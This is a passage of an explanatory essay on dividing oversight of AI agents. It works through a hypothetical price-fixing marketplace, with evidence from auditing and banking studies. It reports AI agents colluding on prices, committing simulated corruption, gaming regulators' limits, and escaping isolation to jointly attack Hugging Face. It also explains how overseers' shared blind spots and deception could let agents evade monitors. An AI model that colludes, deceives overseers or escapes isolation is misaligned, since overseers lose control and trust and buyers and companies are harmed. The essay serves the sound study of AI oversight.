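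They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to 12,032 others. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. In the set of 71, the models matched 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong answers. In the set of 349, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

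Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when different companies had built them. A marketplace that buys the five best overseers could therefore get less variety than if it bought five mediocre ones.

Random choice is a low standard, however, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate the result, since two models that gave the right answer would both be marked wrong.

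An enforcement body usually needs a yes-or-no answer about whether a violation occurred. What matters then is how often two overseers are wrong about the same case. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing measure of this:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models would both be right or both be wrong, given each one's accuracy. A *k* of zero means two models agree as often as independent models would, and a *k* of one means they always agree. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to distinguish between wrong answers and to use the probability a model gives each answer.

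Suppose two overseers each judge 90 percent of cases correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right in 81 percent of cases and both wrong in 1 percent, so their expected agreement is 82 percent. If they actually agree in 91 percent of cases, *k* is 0.5, and both are wrong in 5.5 percent. A designer who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint mistakes by a factor of 5.5.

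Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

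Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used models as judges. A judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it could not recognise the right answer to a question it had got wrong. Even if nobody has bribed or biased it, an overseer like this is already partly unable to judge a more capable agent.

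Similar overseers can also over-enforce together. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. Some of that agreement is reasonable, because a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere. But an applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to be rated differently elsewhere than if the 20 firms judged independently.

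The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The mistakes of the more accurate models were more alike. The study does not establish why, and both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions and on models that newer ones have since surpassed. They are good evidence that models from different developers won't necessarily make different mistakes, but they cannot be used to estimate how often two current overseers would miss the same price-fixing scheme.

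Similar models can also make innocent firms look guilty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that trading agents with the same training data or architecture may behave alike without coordinating. An overseer might mistake this similarity for a conspiracy.

The marketplace could test overseers on past cases with known answers and choose a set whose members rarely miss the same ones. This may mean leaving out the second most accurate overseer, since a slightly weaker one is often more useful if it catches what the best one misses. The marketplace could also include a check that uses no language model, such as a formula that compares prices with costs.

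### Evaluators who depend on the developer

Outside evaluators need access to a company's AI models to test them, and usually only the company can grant it. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to doing so and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

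An embedded evaluator could see things an outside tester never would, such as problems that appear during training or incidents that staff discuss only internally. This would help keep the evaluator from being outgrown. But an evaluator who works in the company's offices every day can more easily adopt the company's outlook, and has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement.

The evaluator might soften a damaging finding without anyone asking it to, like the tribunal member whose reappointment was up to the market authority's director. If several developers used the same evaluation group, or if every group recruited from the same few developers, the evaluations could also all fail for the same reason.

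Like any other auditor, an embedded evaluator needs independence in how it is appointed and how it reports. It also needs a guarantee that the company cannot end its access early. A second team could repeat a random sample of the evaluator's tests, as researchers did with pollution auditors in India.

### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to have their pollution audited every year. The factories hire and pay the auditors, who send their reports to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

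The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Technical staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

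Late in the second year, the staff also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the results for particulates, a type of air pollution. "Just under the limit" means 75 to 100 percent of the limit.

| Particulate readings | Auditors reported | Re-measurement found |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, just under the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Old system, over the limit | 7% | 59% |
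| New system, just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

Readings can cluster just under a limit even when auditors are honest. Factories may clean up only as much as the law requires, or the regulator may have set the limit where factories could easily meet it. But the re-measured readings did not cluster there, although they would have in either case.

Some auditors may have reported false readings to save effort rather than to protect polluters. Auditors also reported very clean plants as only just within the limit. Factories could reportedly buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees, less than the measurements cost, so some auditors probably made up plausible numbers instead of measuring.

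Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Actual pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

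Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes supported one another. For example, a higher fee alone would not stop a factory from paying for a false report, and an auditor who still needed factories to choose him would profit from a reputation for leniency even if someone sometimes checked his work.

Re-measuring a fifth of the readings can still catch an auditor who cheats often. If he falsifies ten readings, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of being re-measured, he has about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check. The engineering colleges also had little reason to please the factories, because the rules did not allow the colleges to audit plants of this type.

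### When two examiners rate the same bank

Unlike pollution, the competence of a bank's managers can't be measured with an instrument, but a government can compare what different examiners conclude about the same bank. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied American banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting.

The examiners normally alternate every 12 or 18 months and apply the same rules. They rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The schedule is fixed in advance, so federal examiners do not arrive simply because a bank is in trouble. If federal examiners rate the same banks more harshly on average, the difference probably comes from the examiners.

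Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and only 45 percent of the upgrades. The average rating therefore got worse after federal inspections and better after state ones. The gap was largest in ratings of management quality, where examiners had the most discretion.

Several results suggest that state examiners were too lenient rather than sensibly correcting for excessive federal strictness. States with a larger gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures. Within the sample, banks that federal examiners had rated much more harshly than state examiners were also more likely to get into serious trouble later. Federal inspections did not noticeably reduce the growth of lending. These correlations do not prove that leniency caused the failures.

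In the April 2013 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues found no support for regulatory capture as the cause of the saw-tooth pattern, although the pattern looks like capture and the 2012 version had named it as one possible explanation. State examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high, which suggests that they were trying to protect the local economy. States that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced examiners were stricter. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were also stricter, which is the opposite of what we would expect if job offers led to capture.

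This evidence does not rule out capture in individual cases. Agarwal and colleagues counted job moves from online CVs, and a statewide measure of corruption is weak evidence about one examiner and one bank. State examiners were also more lenient towards larger banks, which pay them higher fees. But there are innocent explanations for this too, since larger banks employ more people and are harder to understand.

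Rotation revealed the difference between the examiners, but it also seems to have weakened supervision. Before rotation, both examiners inspected the banks in the same cycle. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks that switched to rotation with similar banks whose supervision stayed the same. The banks that switched began getting better ratings and reporting fewer bad loans, probably because the stricter examiner now came half as often.

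A predictable schedule also gave banks time to prepare. Some of their reported figures began to change in the six months before federal examiners arrived. Choosing the examiner and the date at random would keep the comparison fair and make such preparation harder.

### Rotating AI overseers

Human agencies sometimes rotate staff so that inspectors do not adopt the outlook of the firms they inspect. Idowu and colleagues propose something similar for AI systems. A platform could change which overseer watches which agents, change the overseers' settings, or retrain the overseers on new data. Agents that had learned to avoid one overseer's checks would then face different ones.

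Idowu and colleagues propose this but do not test it. The studies of correlated errors suggest that replacing one leading model with another may change less than it seems to, because the new model may miss the same things. An agent that has learned to hide a pattern from the first model might also be able to hide it from the replacement.

Changing overseers often also has drawbacks. A human inspector who moves on takes knowledge of the firm with them, and a newly installed overseer may raise more false alarms until its operators have adjusted it. The marketplace could instead keep one overseer in place for a year and give a second a random sample of the same trades each month. It could then compare the two overseers' results without losing what the first had learned.

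Idowu and colleagues also recommend that the team responsible for improving an agent's performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion. Otherwise, the team could raise a threshold so that a violation went undetected, no matter which overseer was on duty.

### What capture would look like

Suppose the marketplace assigns trades at random to its two authorities, North and South. The table shows how many suspicious trades each flags out of every 1,000 it reviews.

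| | The five large firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 20 |
| South | 30 | 30 |

North flags fewer trades in both columns, which may only mean that it is more cautious. That would account for a gap of about 10 per 1,000, but the gap for the five large firms is 25, which leaves 15 unexplained. An authority that is lenient towards everyone may be cautious, lazy or short of staff. If it is especially lenient towards the firms with the most to offer it, capture becomes a more likely explanation.

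The marketplace would need plenty of data before accusing anyone. Chance alone could produce an extra gap of 15 with 1,000 trades in each of the four groups, but would be very unlikely to with 10,000 in each. Even then, South might be persecuting the large firms, so a third body should re-examine a random sample of the trades on which North and South would have disagreed.

Planted violations can help distinguish capture from other failures. The marketplace could insert rule-breaking test trades that appear to come from different firms.

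| What the authority misses | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Easy violations by any firm | Carelessness or too little staff |
| Only sophisticated violations, by any firm | The firms' agents have outgrown it |
| Easy violations, but only by certain firms | Capture or a shared outlook |
| The same violations that every other authority misses | A common cause |

The tests work only if the authorities cannot recognise them. A captured analyst who knew which trades were planted would flag those and ignore the real ones. Whoever plants the trades should therefore work for neither authority, and should change methods often enough that nobody learns what a test looks like.

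Comparing authorities can't reveal a failure they all share. If federal and state examiners had been equally lenient, bank ratings would have shown no saw-tooth pattern, however many banks were in trouble. If North and South use similar models and the same logs, the marketplace needs evidence from another source. It could compare what buyers paid with the firms' costs, or hire a team to plan a price-fixing scheme in a test version of the marketplace and see whether anyone notices.

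## Dividing authority over AI agents that may outgrow their overseers

Planted test trades might one day show that all of the marketplace's authorities miss the same sophisticated schemes, whichever firm runs them. Safer budgets or new appointment rules would do little about this, because the staff are already loyal but can't see what the agents are doing.

Dividing authority over AI agents therefore raises two questions, whether it keeps the overseers loyal and whether it keeps them able to detect and stop violations as the agents improve. Most of the evidence from constitutions, bribery and shared resources bears on the first. But loyal overseers can still be ineffective. For example, a marketplace could have five incorruptible authorities that fail to stop almost every price-fixing scheme.

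### What five weak overseers can catch

Suppose five overseers independently examine the same conduct, and any one of them can act alone. If each catches 30 percent of violations, the chance that all five miss a given violation is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so together they catch about 83 percent.

If the agents improve until each of the five overseers catches only 2 percent of violations, the chance that all five miss a violation is 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. Together they would catch less than 10 percent.

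If *n* independent overseers each catch a share *p* of violations, together they catch a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is very small, this is close to *n* times *p*, so five overseers catch about five times as many violations as one but still miss nearly all of them.

| Each overseer catches | Five together catch | Overseers needed to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 7 |
| 10% | 41% | 22 |
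| 5% | 23% | 45 |
| 2% | 9.6% | 114 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 230 |

A 40 percent chance of punishment already makes price-fixing unprofitable, so the marketplace does not need to catch 90 percent of cases. Two overseers who each catch 30 percent are enough. If each catches only 2 percent, the marketplace needs 26 overseers. If each costs $3 million a year to run, together they cost $78 million a year, more than three times what the scheme costs buyers. The marketplace could instead keep five overseers and raise the penalty, but the penalty would have to be about $250 million, which the firms might not have.

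Requiring several bodies to agree means even fewer violations are punished if each body has to notice the violation independently. If punishment takes three votes out of five, overseers who each detect 30 percent of violations would punish only 16 percent, and overseers who each detect 2 percent would punish fewer than one in 10,000. But an overseer that finds evidence can show it to the others, and checking evidence is usually easier than finding it. A scheme hidden among a million orders may be fairly obvious once somebody points to the forty orders that matter. The bodies should therefore search separately and share what they find before voting.

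These figures assume that the overseers miss violations independently, which is doubtful, since language models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Suppose 60 percent of schemes are too sophisticated for any of the overseers, and each overseer catches 75 percent of the rest. Each still catches 30 percent overall, as in the first example, but five together catch just under 40 percent instead of 83 percent, and adding more would barely help. In the marketplace, price-fixing would remain slightly profitable however many overseers there were.

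A designer who knew only each overseer's success rate could not tell these two situations apart. The marketplace would have to give all five overseers the same planted violations and count the ones they all miss. It would also learn where to spend its money, because a single new overseer that caught half of the difficult schemes would raise the share caught from 40 to about 70 percent.

### Whether agents can keep a side deal

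If the overseers are themselves AI systems, the five firms cannot influence them by offering cash or a future job. An overseer and the agents it watches might still settle into a pattern of leniency without agreeing to one. Direct evidence is scarce, and the closest evidence comes from experiments on sellers.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) put pricing agents in repeated competition. Agents built on language models raised prices above the competitive level if they gave enough weight to future profits. Two such agents raised prices by 22 percent and three by 36 percent, but four raised them by only 11 percent and five by 3 percent.

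A language-model agent did not reach lasting coordination within 1,000 rounds when paired with an agent that used Q-learning, a simpler method that learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward. They failed because the Q-learning agent could not interpret the price patterns that the language-model agent used to invite cooperation.

This is another reason for the marketplace to include an overseer that uses no language model, since such an overseer may be harder to draw into an unspoken deal. The comparison is loose, however, because a seller who breaks a price agreement wins customers, while an overseer gains nothing from breaking its silence unless someone has arranged a reward.

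AI agents can also act together on a large scale. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which tests AI agents, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and joined the attack. A safety plan that assumed the agents were independent would have been badly wrong.

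Those agents all came from one developer, so the incident doesn't show that agents from rival developers would cooperate as readily. But it is a strong warning against having many copies of one model watch each other and counting each copy as a separate overseer.

The incident also shows the value and limits of independent bodies. Hugging Face, an organisation outside the developer, disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. But METR's report came about six weeks after the break-in, so it could only explain what had gone wrong and help prevent a repeat.

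### Copying authority or dividing it

Adding a second agent to a system divides authority if the existing agent needs the new one's consent. Giving the new agent the same powers as the existing one only copies authority. *AuthorityLens* (2026) measures how divided authority is by the average number of parties that must act together to bring about each outcome the system can produce.

Suppose a company has an agent that pays invoices, with a 5 percent chance of going wrong. If a second agent with the same, independent chance of going wrong can also make payments, the chance that at least one goes wrong is almost 10 percent. If the second agent must instead approve every payment, a fraudulent one goes through only if both go wrong, a 0.25 percent chance. The two systems might look much the same in a diagram, since each has two agents.

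A designer should divide the power to do damage but let each overseer raise an alarm alone. Suppose two overseers each independently notice 30 percent of violations. If either can report a violation, they report 51 percent of them. If both have to notice it first, they report 9 percent.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a design for company information systems in which AI agents diagnose problems and propose actions, and a separate policy layer decides which actions to allow. A human engineer drafts the policies, two other people must sign them, and the agents cannot write to the policy store. An attacker who gains control of an agent therefore cannot loosen its rules without also compromising two people.

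But the policy layer can apply its rules correctly and still approve a forbidden action if its information is false. Suppose the rules let an agent buy only from suppliers that have passed a safety inspection, and the agent itself reports which suppliers have passed. If the agent lies, the policy layer will approve a forbidden purchase. The design therefore requires that other components confirm the facts that decide a case, or that the policy layer collect them itself.

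Fixed software of this kind does quite well on loyalty because it has no career and no outlook to share with the agent it checks. Its ability is more limited because it can check only the facts that someone thought to put in the rules. An agent that finds a harmful action nobody anticipated may be able to pass the check without lying.

### AI agents in government roles

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) made the most direct attempt to test different constitutions on AI agents. They had language models play government institutions, such as a treasury, a central bank or a parliament, and looked for bribery, favouritism, cover-ups and other abuses.

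They compared three invented governments, labelled communist, socialist and federal, none of which was a model of a real country. The communist one had 21 institutions and a concentrated executive. The socialist one had 23, including an elected parliament, a constitutional court and an electoral commission. The federal one had 28, with separate executive, legislative and judicial branches, independent agencies and an audit office.

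Six models each played all three governments, for a total of 180 runs. Each model completed 10 runs per government, except GPT-5 mini, which completed 8 communist, 10 socialist and 12 federal runs. The table shows the share of runs in which an AI judge found at least one clear abuse.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
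| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The structure of government seems to have mattered for some of the models, but the government with the most clearly separated powers did best only with Qwen3.5-2B, and by a single run. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it did worst, with abuses in eight of ten runs, compared with one of ten for the socialist government. Even that gap is uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence intervals (44 to 97 percent and 0 to 45 percent) overlap slightly.

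This test did not isolate the effect of dividing power, because the socialist government also had a parliament and a court. The governments also differed in size, and a run counted as a failure if there was a single abuse anywhere. If each institution had an independent 3 percent chance of misbehaving, a government with 21 institutions would fail in 47 percent of runs and one with 28 would fail in 57 percent, even if structure made no difference.

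Each simulation also used the same model for every institution, much as one party might fill every branch of a real government. The federal government's court, audit office and president had different instructions, but using a different model for each would have been a fairer test of Madison's idea.

Qwen3.5-4B committed abuses, including severe ones, in every run under every government. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru take this as a sign that a sufficiently capable model can overwhelm any structure, but their own results fit that explanation poorly. The larger Qwen3.5-9B committed severe corruption in only half of its socialist runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, surely more capable than either, had some of the lowest rates in the study. Capability may not be the reason some models defeated all three structures.

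The AI judge scored 28,112 pieces of transcript, about 156 per run. When people checked 200 pieces, they agreed with 82 percent of the abuses it reported, and it had caught 74 percent of the abuses they identified. With so many pieces in each run, an occasional false report could make a clean run count as failed. Developers have released stronger models since the study appeared in March 2026, so its percentages are a poor guide to how current agents would behave.

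### When more review makes agents worse

Additional checks can also stop agents from doing their work. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) turned seven historical governments into ways of organising AI agents and gave each the same set of tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed under four of those arrangements and by a single agent working alone.

| Arrangement | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
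|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31% | 22% | 64% |
| US federal government | 43% | 13% | 51% |
| Tang dynasty China | 88% | 22% | 27% |
| Mongol Empire | 59% | 67% | 46% |
| Edo-period Japan | 84% | 12% | 88% |

The Mongol arrangement passed work down a simple chain of command, and the Japanese one split it among domains that worked in parallel. The Tang arrangement had one review stage, which could send a plan back for revision. Five of the American arrangement's nine stages were reviews. It never performed best, and with two of the three models it did worse than a single agent.

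With so much review, a reviewer can keep rejecting the work until the agents run out of steps. The risk depends partly on whether the model can satisfy the reviewer. The Tang arrangement performed best with MiniMax and worst with Gemini, although its rules were the same with both models.

Finishing a task is different from resisting a bribe, and a government that deliberately makes action difficult may be worth having even if it is inefficient. But an enforcement system also has to finish its work. If the marketplace's overseers keep sending a price-fixing case back to one another for revision until the deadline passes, the five firms escape without corrupting anyone. And because the best arrangement changed with the model, the marketplace should retest its procedures whenever it replaces the models that run them.

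### An outside layer that can punish

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents stop colluding when something outside them can penalize them. Two firms run by AI agents repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could profit by dividing the market, with each leaving one product mostly to the other.

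The study compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms tried to maximise their profits. In the second, they also received written instructions not to collude. In the third, they faced an outside sanctioning system that worked in three steps.

1. A program looked for signs of market division in the public results of each round.
2. If it found them, a second program moved the firm through a series of penalties, from a warning to a fine and then suspension. It could impose only penalties that the published rules allowed, and it logged every step.
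3. Each firm received regular notices of its status and could return to good standing by behaving competitively.

The system resembles the rising penalties that Ostrom found in long-lived commons, and its fines must satisfy the same deterrence formula as any other penalty.

Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs (45) without any rules to 5.6 percent (5) with the sanctioning system. The written instructions alone made no reliable difference. A run counted as severe if, for example, production became more than 80 percent more concentrated than under ordinary competition. If the firms would normally have split a product equally, one of them would have to supply about 95 percent of it to reach that level.

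The study used GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the other two. An effect this large across all six pairings is good evidence that enforcement can change what AI agents do when a written rule does not. The study provides little evidence about dividing enforcement, because one system did all the detecting, judging and punishing. The firms could not bribe or tamper with that system.

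Some collusion also remained. The average score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, but 1.8 is still close to "moderate". The system checked for much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so if a firm had found a less visible way to keep prices high, both might have missed it.

None of these experiments properly tests division. A proper test would give one sanctioning system all the evidence in some runs and split the same evidence among three systems in others. The researchers would let the firms offer those systems something in return for leniency, and would repeat the test with more capable firms and unchanged overseers.

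### Agents respond differently to the same overseer

Anto and Vazquez's *Oversight is Not Compliance* (ICML 2026) compares three ways for a regulator to intervene when two AI firms set prices too high. The regulator could log the price without acting on it, ask the agent to revise it once, or veto it.

No method was best for every model. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level. Requests for revision worked better on DeepSeek-Chat V3, whose prices fell below that level. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level under all three methods.

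The agents' private notes suggest why. In them, DeepSeek treated the regulator's limit as a target to exceed, GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a maximum to stay just below, and Claude described the lower price as its own discovery about the market. An inspector who saw only that an agent stayed within the limit might wrongly conclude that it had stopped looking for ways to overcharge.

A designer may not know in advance which oversight method will work on a new agent. This is a modest argument for having several overseers with different methods. But three methods failed on GPT-5.4 mini, and a fourth of the same kind might not have helped.

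The study also compared three sources of information about each agent's strategy: its private notes, its public justification, and a form on which it had to disclose what it was doing. The form was the most informative, but none of the three reliably revealed the strategy. If the marketplace gave each source to a different authority, all three authorities would still depend on what the agent chose to write.

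### A constitution for an economy of agents

AgentCity is a proposed economy of AI agents that would run on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. It would have three branches.

- **Agents make the rules.** They propose, debate and vote on them, and the rules take the form of smart contracts, which are programs that carry out their own terms automatically.
- **Software executes the rules.** It checks each agent's identity and work, and freezes activity that looks abnormal.
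- **Humans judge.** A panel reviews the evidence and can freeze agents or order penalties.

Every agent has a registered human owner who puts down a deposit and can lose it if the agent breaks the rules. A related working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), proposes extending the same division from a single company to joint ventures, supply chains and eventually services across the internet.

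Bribing the human judges could be profitable, although AgentCity calculates that it would make no economic sense. AgentCity recommends seven judges, each with a deposit equal to one-seventh of the project's value. If a briber needs five of them and has to cover their deposits, the bribes cost 71 percent of the project's value. Someone who could steal the whole project would keep the other 29 percent. Dal Bó's conditional offers might lower the cost of the bribes further.

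The designers also admit that the system needs at least one honest branch. If the human judges are corrupt and most of the agents are hostile, the agents will write harmful rules, the software will enforce them, and the judges, who are the last defence, will let it happen.

Honesty alone would not be enough, because the design does not guarantee that the judges will be competent, and they work from records that the executing software produces. An owner's deposit does not deter cheating that the panel cannot detect. A single compromised model could also cause trouble in several branches, so the design recommends using models from more than one provider.

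The designers registered an experiment to test this. In the main part, 200 agents would share a pool of resources for 200 rounds under four levels of governance, starting with none, with ten runs at each level. About 15 percent of the agents would be hostile. Halfway through, the designers would add 15 more hostile agents, five of which would vote as a bloc. They predict that the system will detect at least 80 percent of such blocs within two rounds of voting.

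No results from the experiment have been reported, and the published plan left the choice of main language model open. The collusion it tests would be easy to detect, because the five agents would submit identical votes. The designers acknowledge that smaller groups, or groups that coordinate only on the most important votes, might escape detection indefinitely. Fixed rules would also stand in for the human judges, so even success would provide little evidence about whether real people could keep up.

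### AI as a power to balance

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) takes the constitutional comparison further by arguing that some AI systems now influence society so much that the law should treat them as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It notes that AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and control what information people see, with little human involvement. It does not claim that AI systems are conscious or deserve rights.

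One paper divides power into five types: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories people tell about events), authoritative and physical. It examines where AI changes the balance among four actors and proposes checks at several levels of government to restore it. This approach can address concentrations of power that regulating AI one product at a time might miss. A lender's AI system, for example, might pass every product safety test while a handful of similar systems came to decide who in a country can borrow money.

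Madison's reasoning is hard to apply to AI systems, however, because it relies on officials' ambition. An AI system may not be ambitious, and if it were, few people would want to make it more so. Many AI systems also belong to companies. Treating a company and its AI system as two powers that check each other has the same weakness as relying on a president and a legislature from the same party to do so.

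The proposal is therefore more convincing as a way to find concentrations of power than as a reason to give AI systems a formal share of power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also limit their argument to liberal democracies with market economies, because the checks they describe need working courts and legislatures.

### How far one organisation's control reaches

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, starts with the more practical question of who can act when agents from different organisations meet, and distinguishes three situations.

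| Situation | Example | Who can control the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An insurer's own agents process claims | The insurer controls all of them |
| Federated governance | Many firms' agents trade on a shared platform | Each firm controls its own, under agreed rules |
| Open environments | Agents deal with strangers on the internet | Nobody controls the whole |

The wholesale marketplace is federated. Its operator can require every agent to carry an identity and can remove those that cheat. If the same five firms moved their trade to the open internet, no one could do either, and any enforcement would have to come from many separate organisations adjusting to one another.

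Reid and colleagues describe governance in open environments as polycentric where it exists at all, but having many centres of authority helps little if none of them can identify an offender. Unlike a farmer in Valencia, an agent on the internet may return under a new name after a penalty, and the people it harms may never learn which agent was responsible.

In the framework, one option for an organisation that cannot rely on such governance is to tightly restrict what its agents may do in open environments. This gives up some of the agents' benefit, but the organisation can do it without anyone else's cooperation.

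### Human judgement at machine speed

Dividing authority among people creates a speed problem. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, note that manual checks and periodic reviews are too slow for AI agents. The usual answer is to have more software watch the agents. Almeida and his co-authors worry that each added layer of software leaves less room for human decisions, until only machines can check other machines.

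They prefer many human institutions that set the agents' goals, record who is responsible and carry out audits, with room for local experiments. Their essay does not explain how people would stop a harmful action that takes half a second, and software has to do that part.

Some of the work is naturally slow, though, and people can keep doing it. In the marketplace, software could pause a suspicious order within milliseconds, and human staff could decide the next day whether to suspend the firm. People could also write the rules, hear appeals, choose the overseers and fine the owners. To escape enforcement, a firm would then have to get past both the software and the staff, whose weaknesses are at least partly different.

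This arrangement fails if the human staff see only what the software flags. If the agents learn to avoid being flagged, the staff will receive no cases and have no reason to worry. They also need to see some cases that the software did not choose, such as buyers' complaints and a random sample of ordinary trades.

### How much time division buys

The best argument for dividing authority over increasingly capable agents is that it delays failure and makes it more visible. To illustrate the possible delay with invented numbers, suppose each overseer catches 30 percent of violations today, and that share halves every six months as the agents improve. Suppose also that price-fixing becomes profitable when the overseers' combined share falls below 40 percent.

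| Independent overseers | Time until price-fixing pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 months |
| 5 | 10 months |
| 10 | 16 months |
| 20 | 21 months |

Each doubling of the number of overseers adds roughly six months and doubles the cost. Doubling every overseer's catch rate would also add six months, so better tools may soon become cheaper than more overseers.

The delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it. Ten months might be enough to train overseers on the newest schemes or to limit what the agents may do. If the marketplace carries on as before, its buyers will still lose $24 million a year, starting ten months later.

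Weak overseers are also more useful against harms that continue over time than against sudden, irreversible ones. A price-fixing scheme continues month after month. If five overseers each have a 2 percent chance of noticing it in any month, and every month is a fresh chance, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of them notices within a year. The buyers can then get their money back. But if an agent destroys a company's records in one afternoon, the overseers get only one chance to notice, with a probability of less than 10 percent, and punishing the owner later will not restore the records.

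The case against division is that a large enough gap in ability removes even these chances. If no overseer can recognise an agent's scheme, it will go undetected in the twelfth month as easily as in the first. The agent may also give false information to every body at once, or persuade each of them that nothing is wrong. Independent budgets and appointments don't prevent this, because the agent is better at deceiving every one of them than they are at checking it.

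How serious this is depends partly on what the overseers have to do. An overseer that blocks only the violations it recognises becomes useless once it can no longer recognise them, while one that allows only what it can confirm to be safe blocks more and more as the agents become harder to understand. Suppose agents propose 1,000 unusual contracts a day, ten of them harmful, and the overseers can fully understand 300. Blocking the other 700 would stop about seven harmful contracts and about 693 harmless ones. That would be far too many harmless contracts to block in everyday trade, but it might be acceptable for transfers of a company's entire savings.

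Some limits work even if nobody understands the agent. One body could control how much money it can spend, another which networks it can reach, and a third how fast it can trade. Even an agent that can fool every analyst cannot spend from an account it cannot access. This is division in the sense of *AuthorityLens*, because all three bodies would have to fail before the agent could cause the most harm it is capable of. But the Hugging Face break-in began in an evaluation with supposedly isolated agents, so a designer should not assume that such barriers will hold against agents that are good at getting around them.

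Division is therefore most useful while the gap is moderate, when each overseer still catches a fair share of violations and different overseers catch different ones. The marketplace can check whether this is still true by planting violations every month and measuring the share its overseers catch together. It could also decide in advance that if this share falls below 40 percent, every agent must trade more slowly until it recovers. The five large firms would object, and since their agents handle a third of all trade, the marketplace would need a body willing to slow them down anyway.
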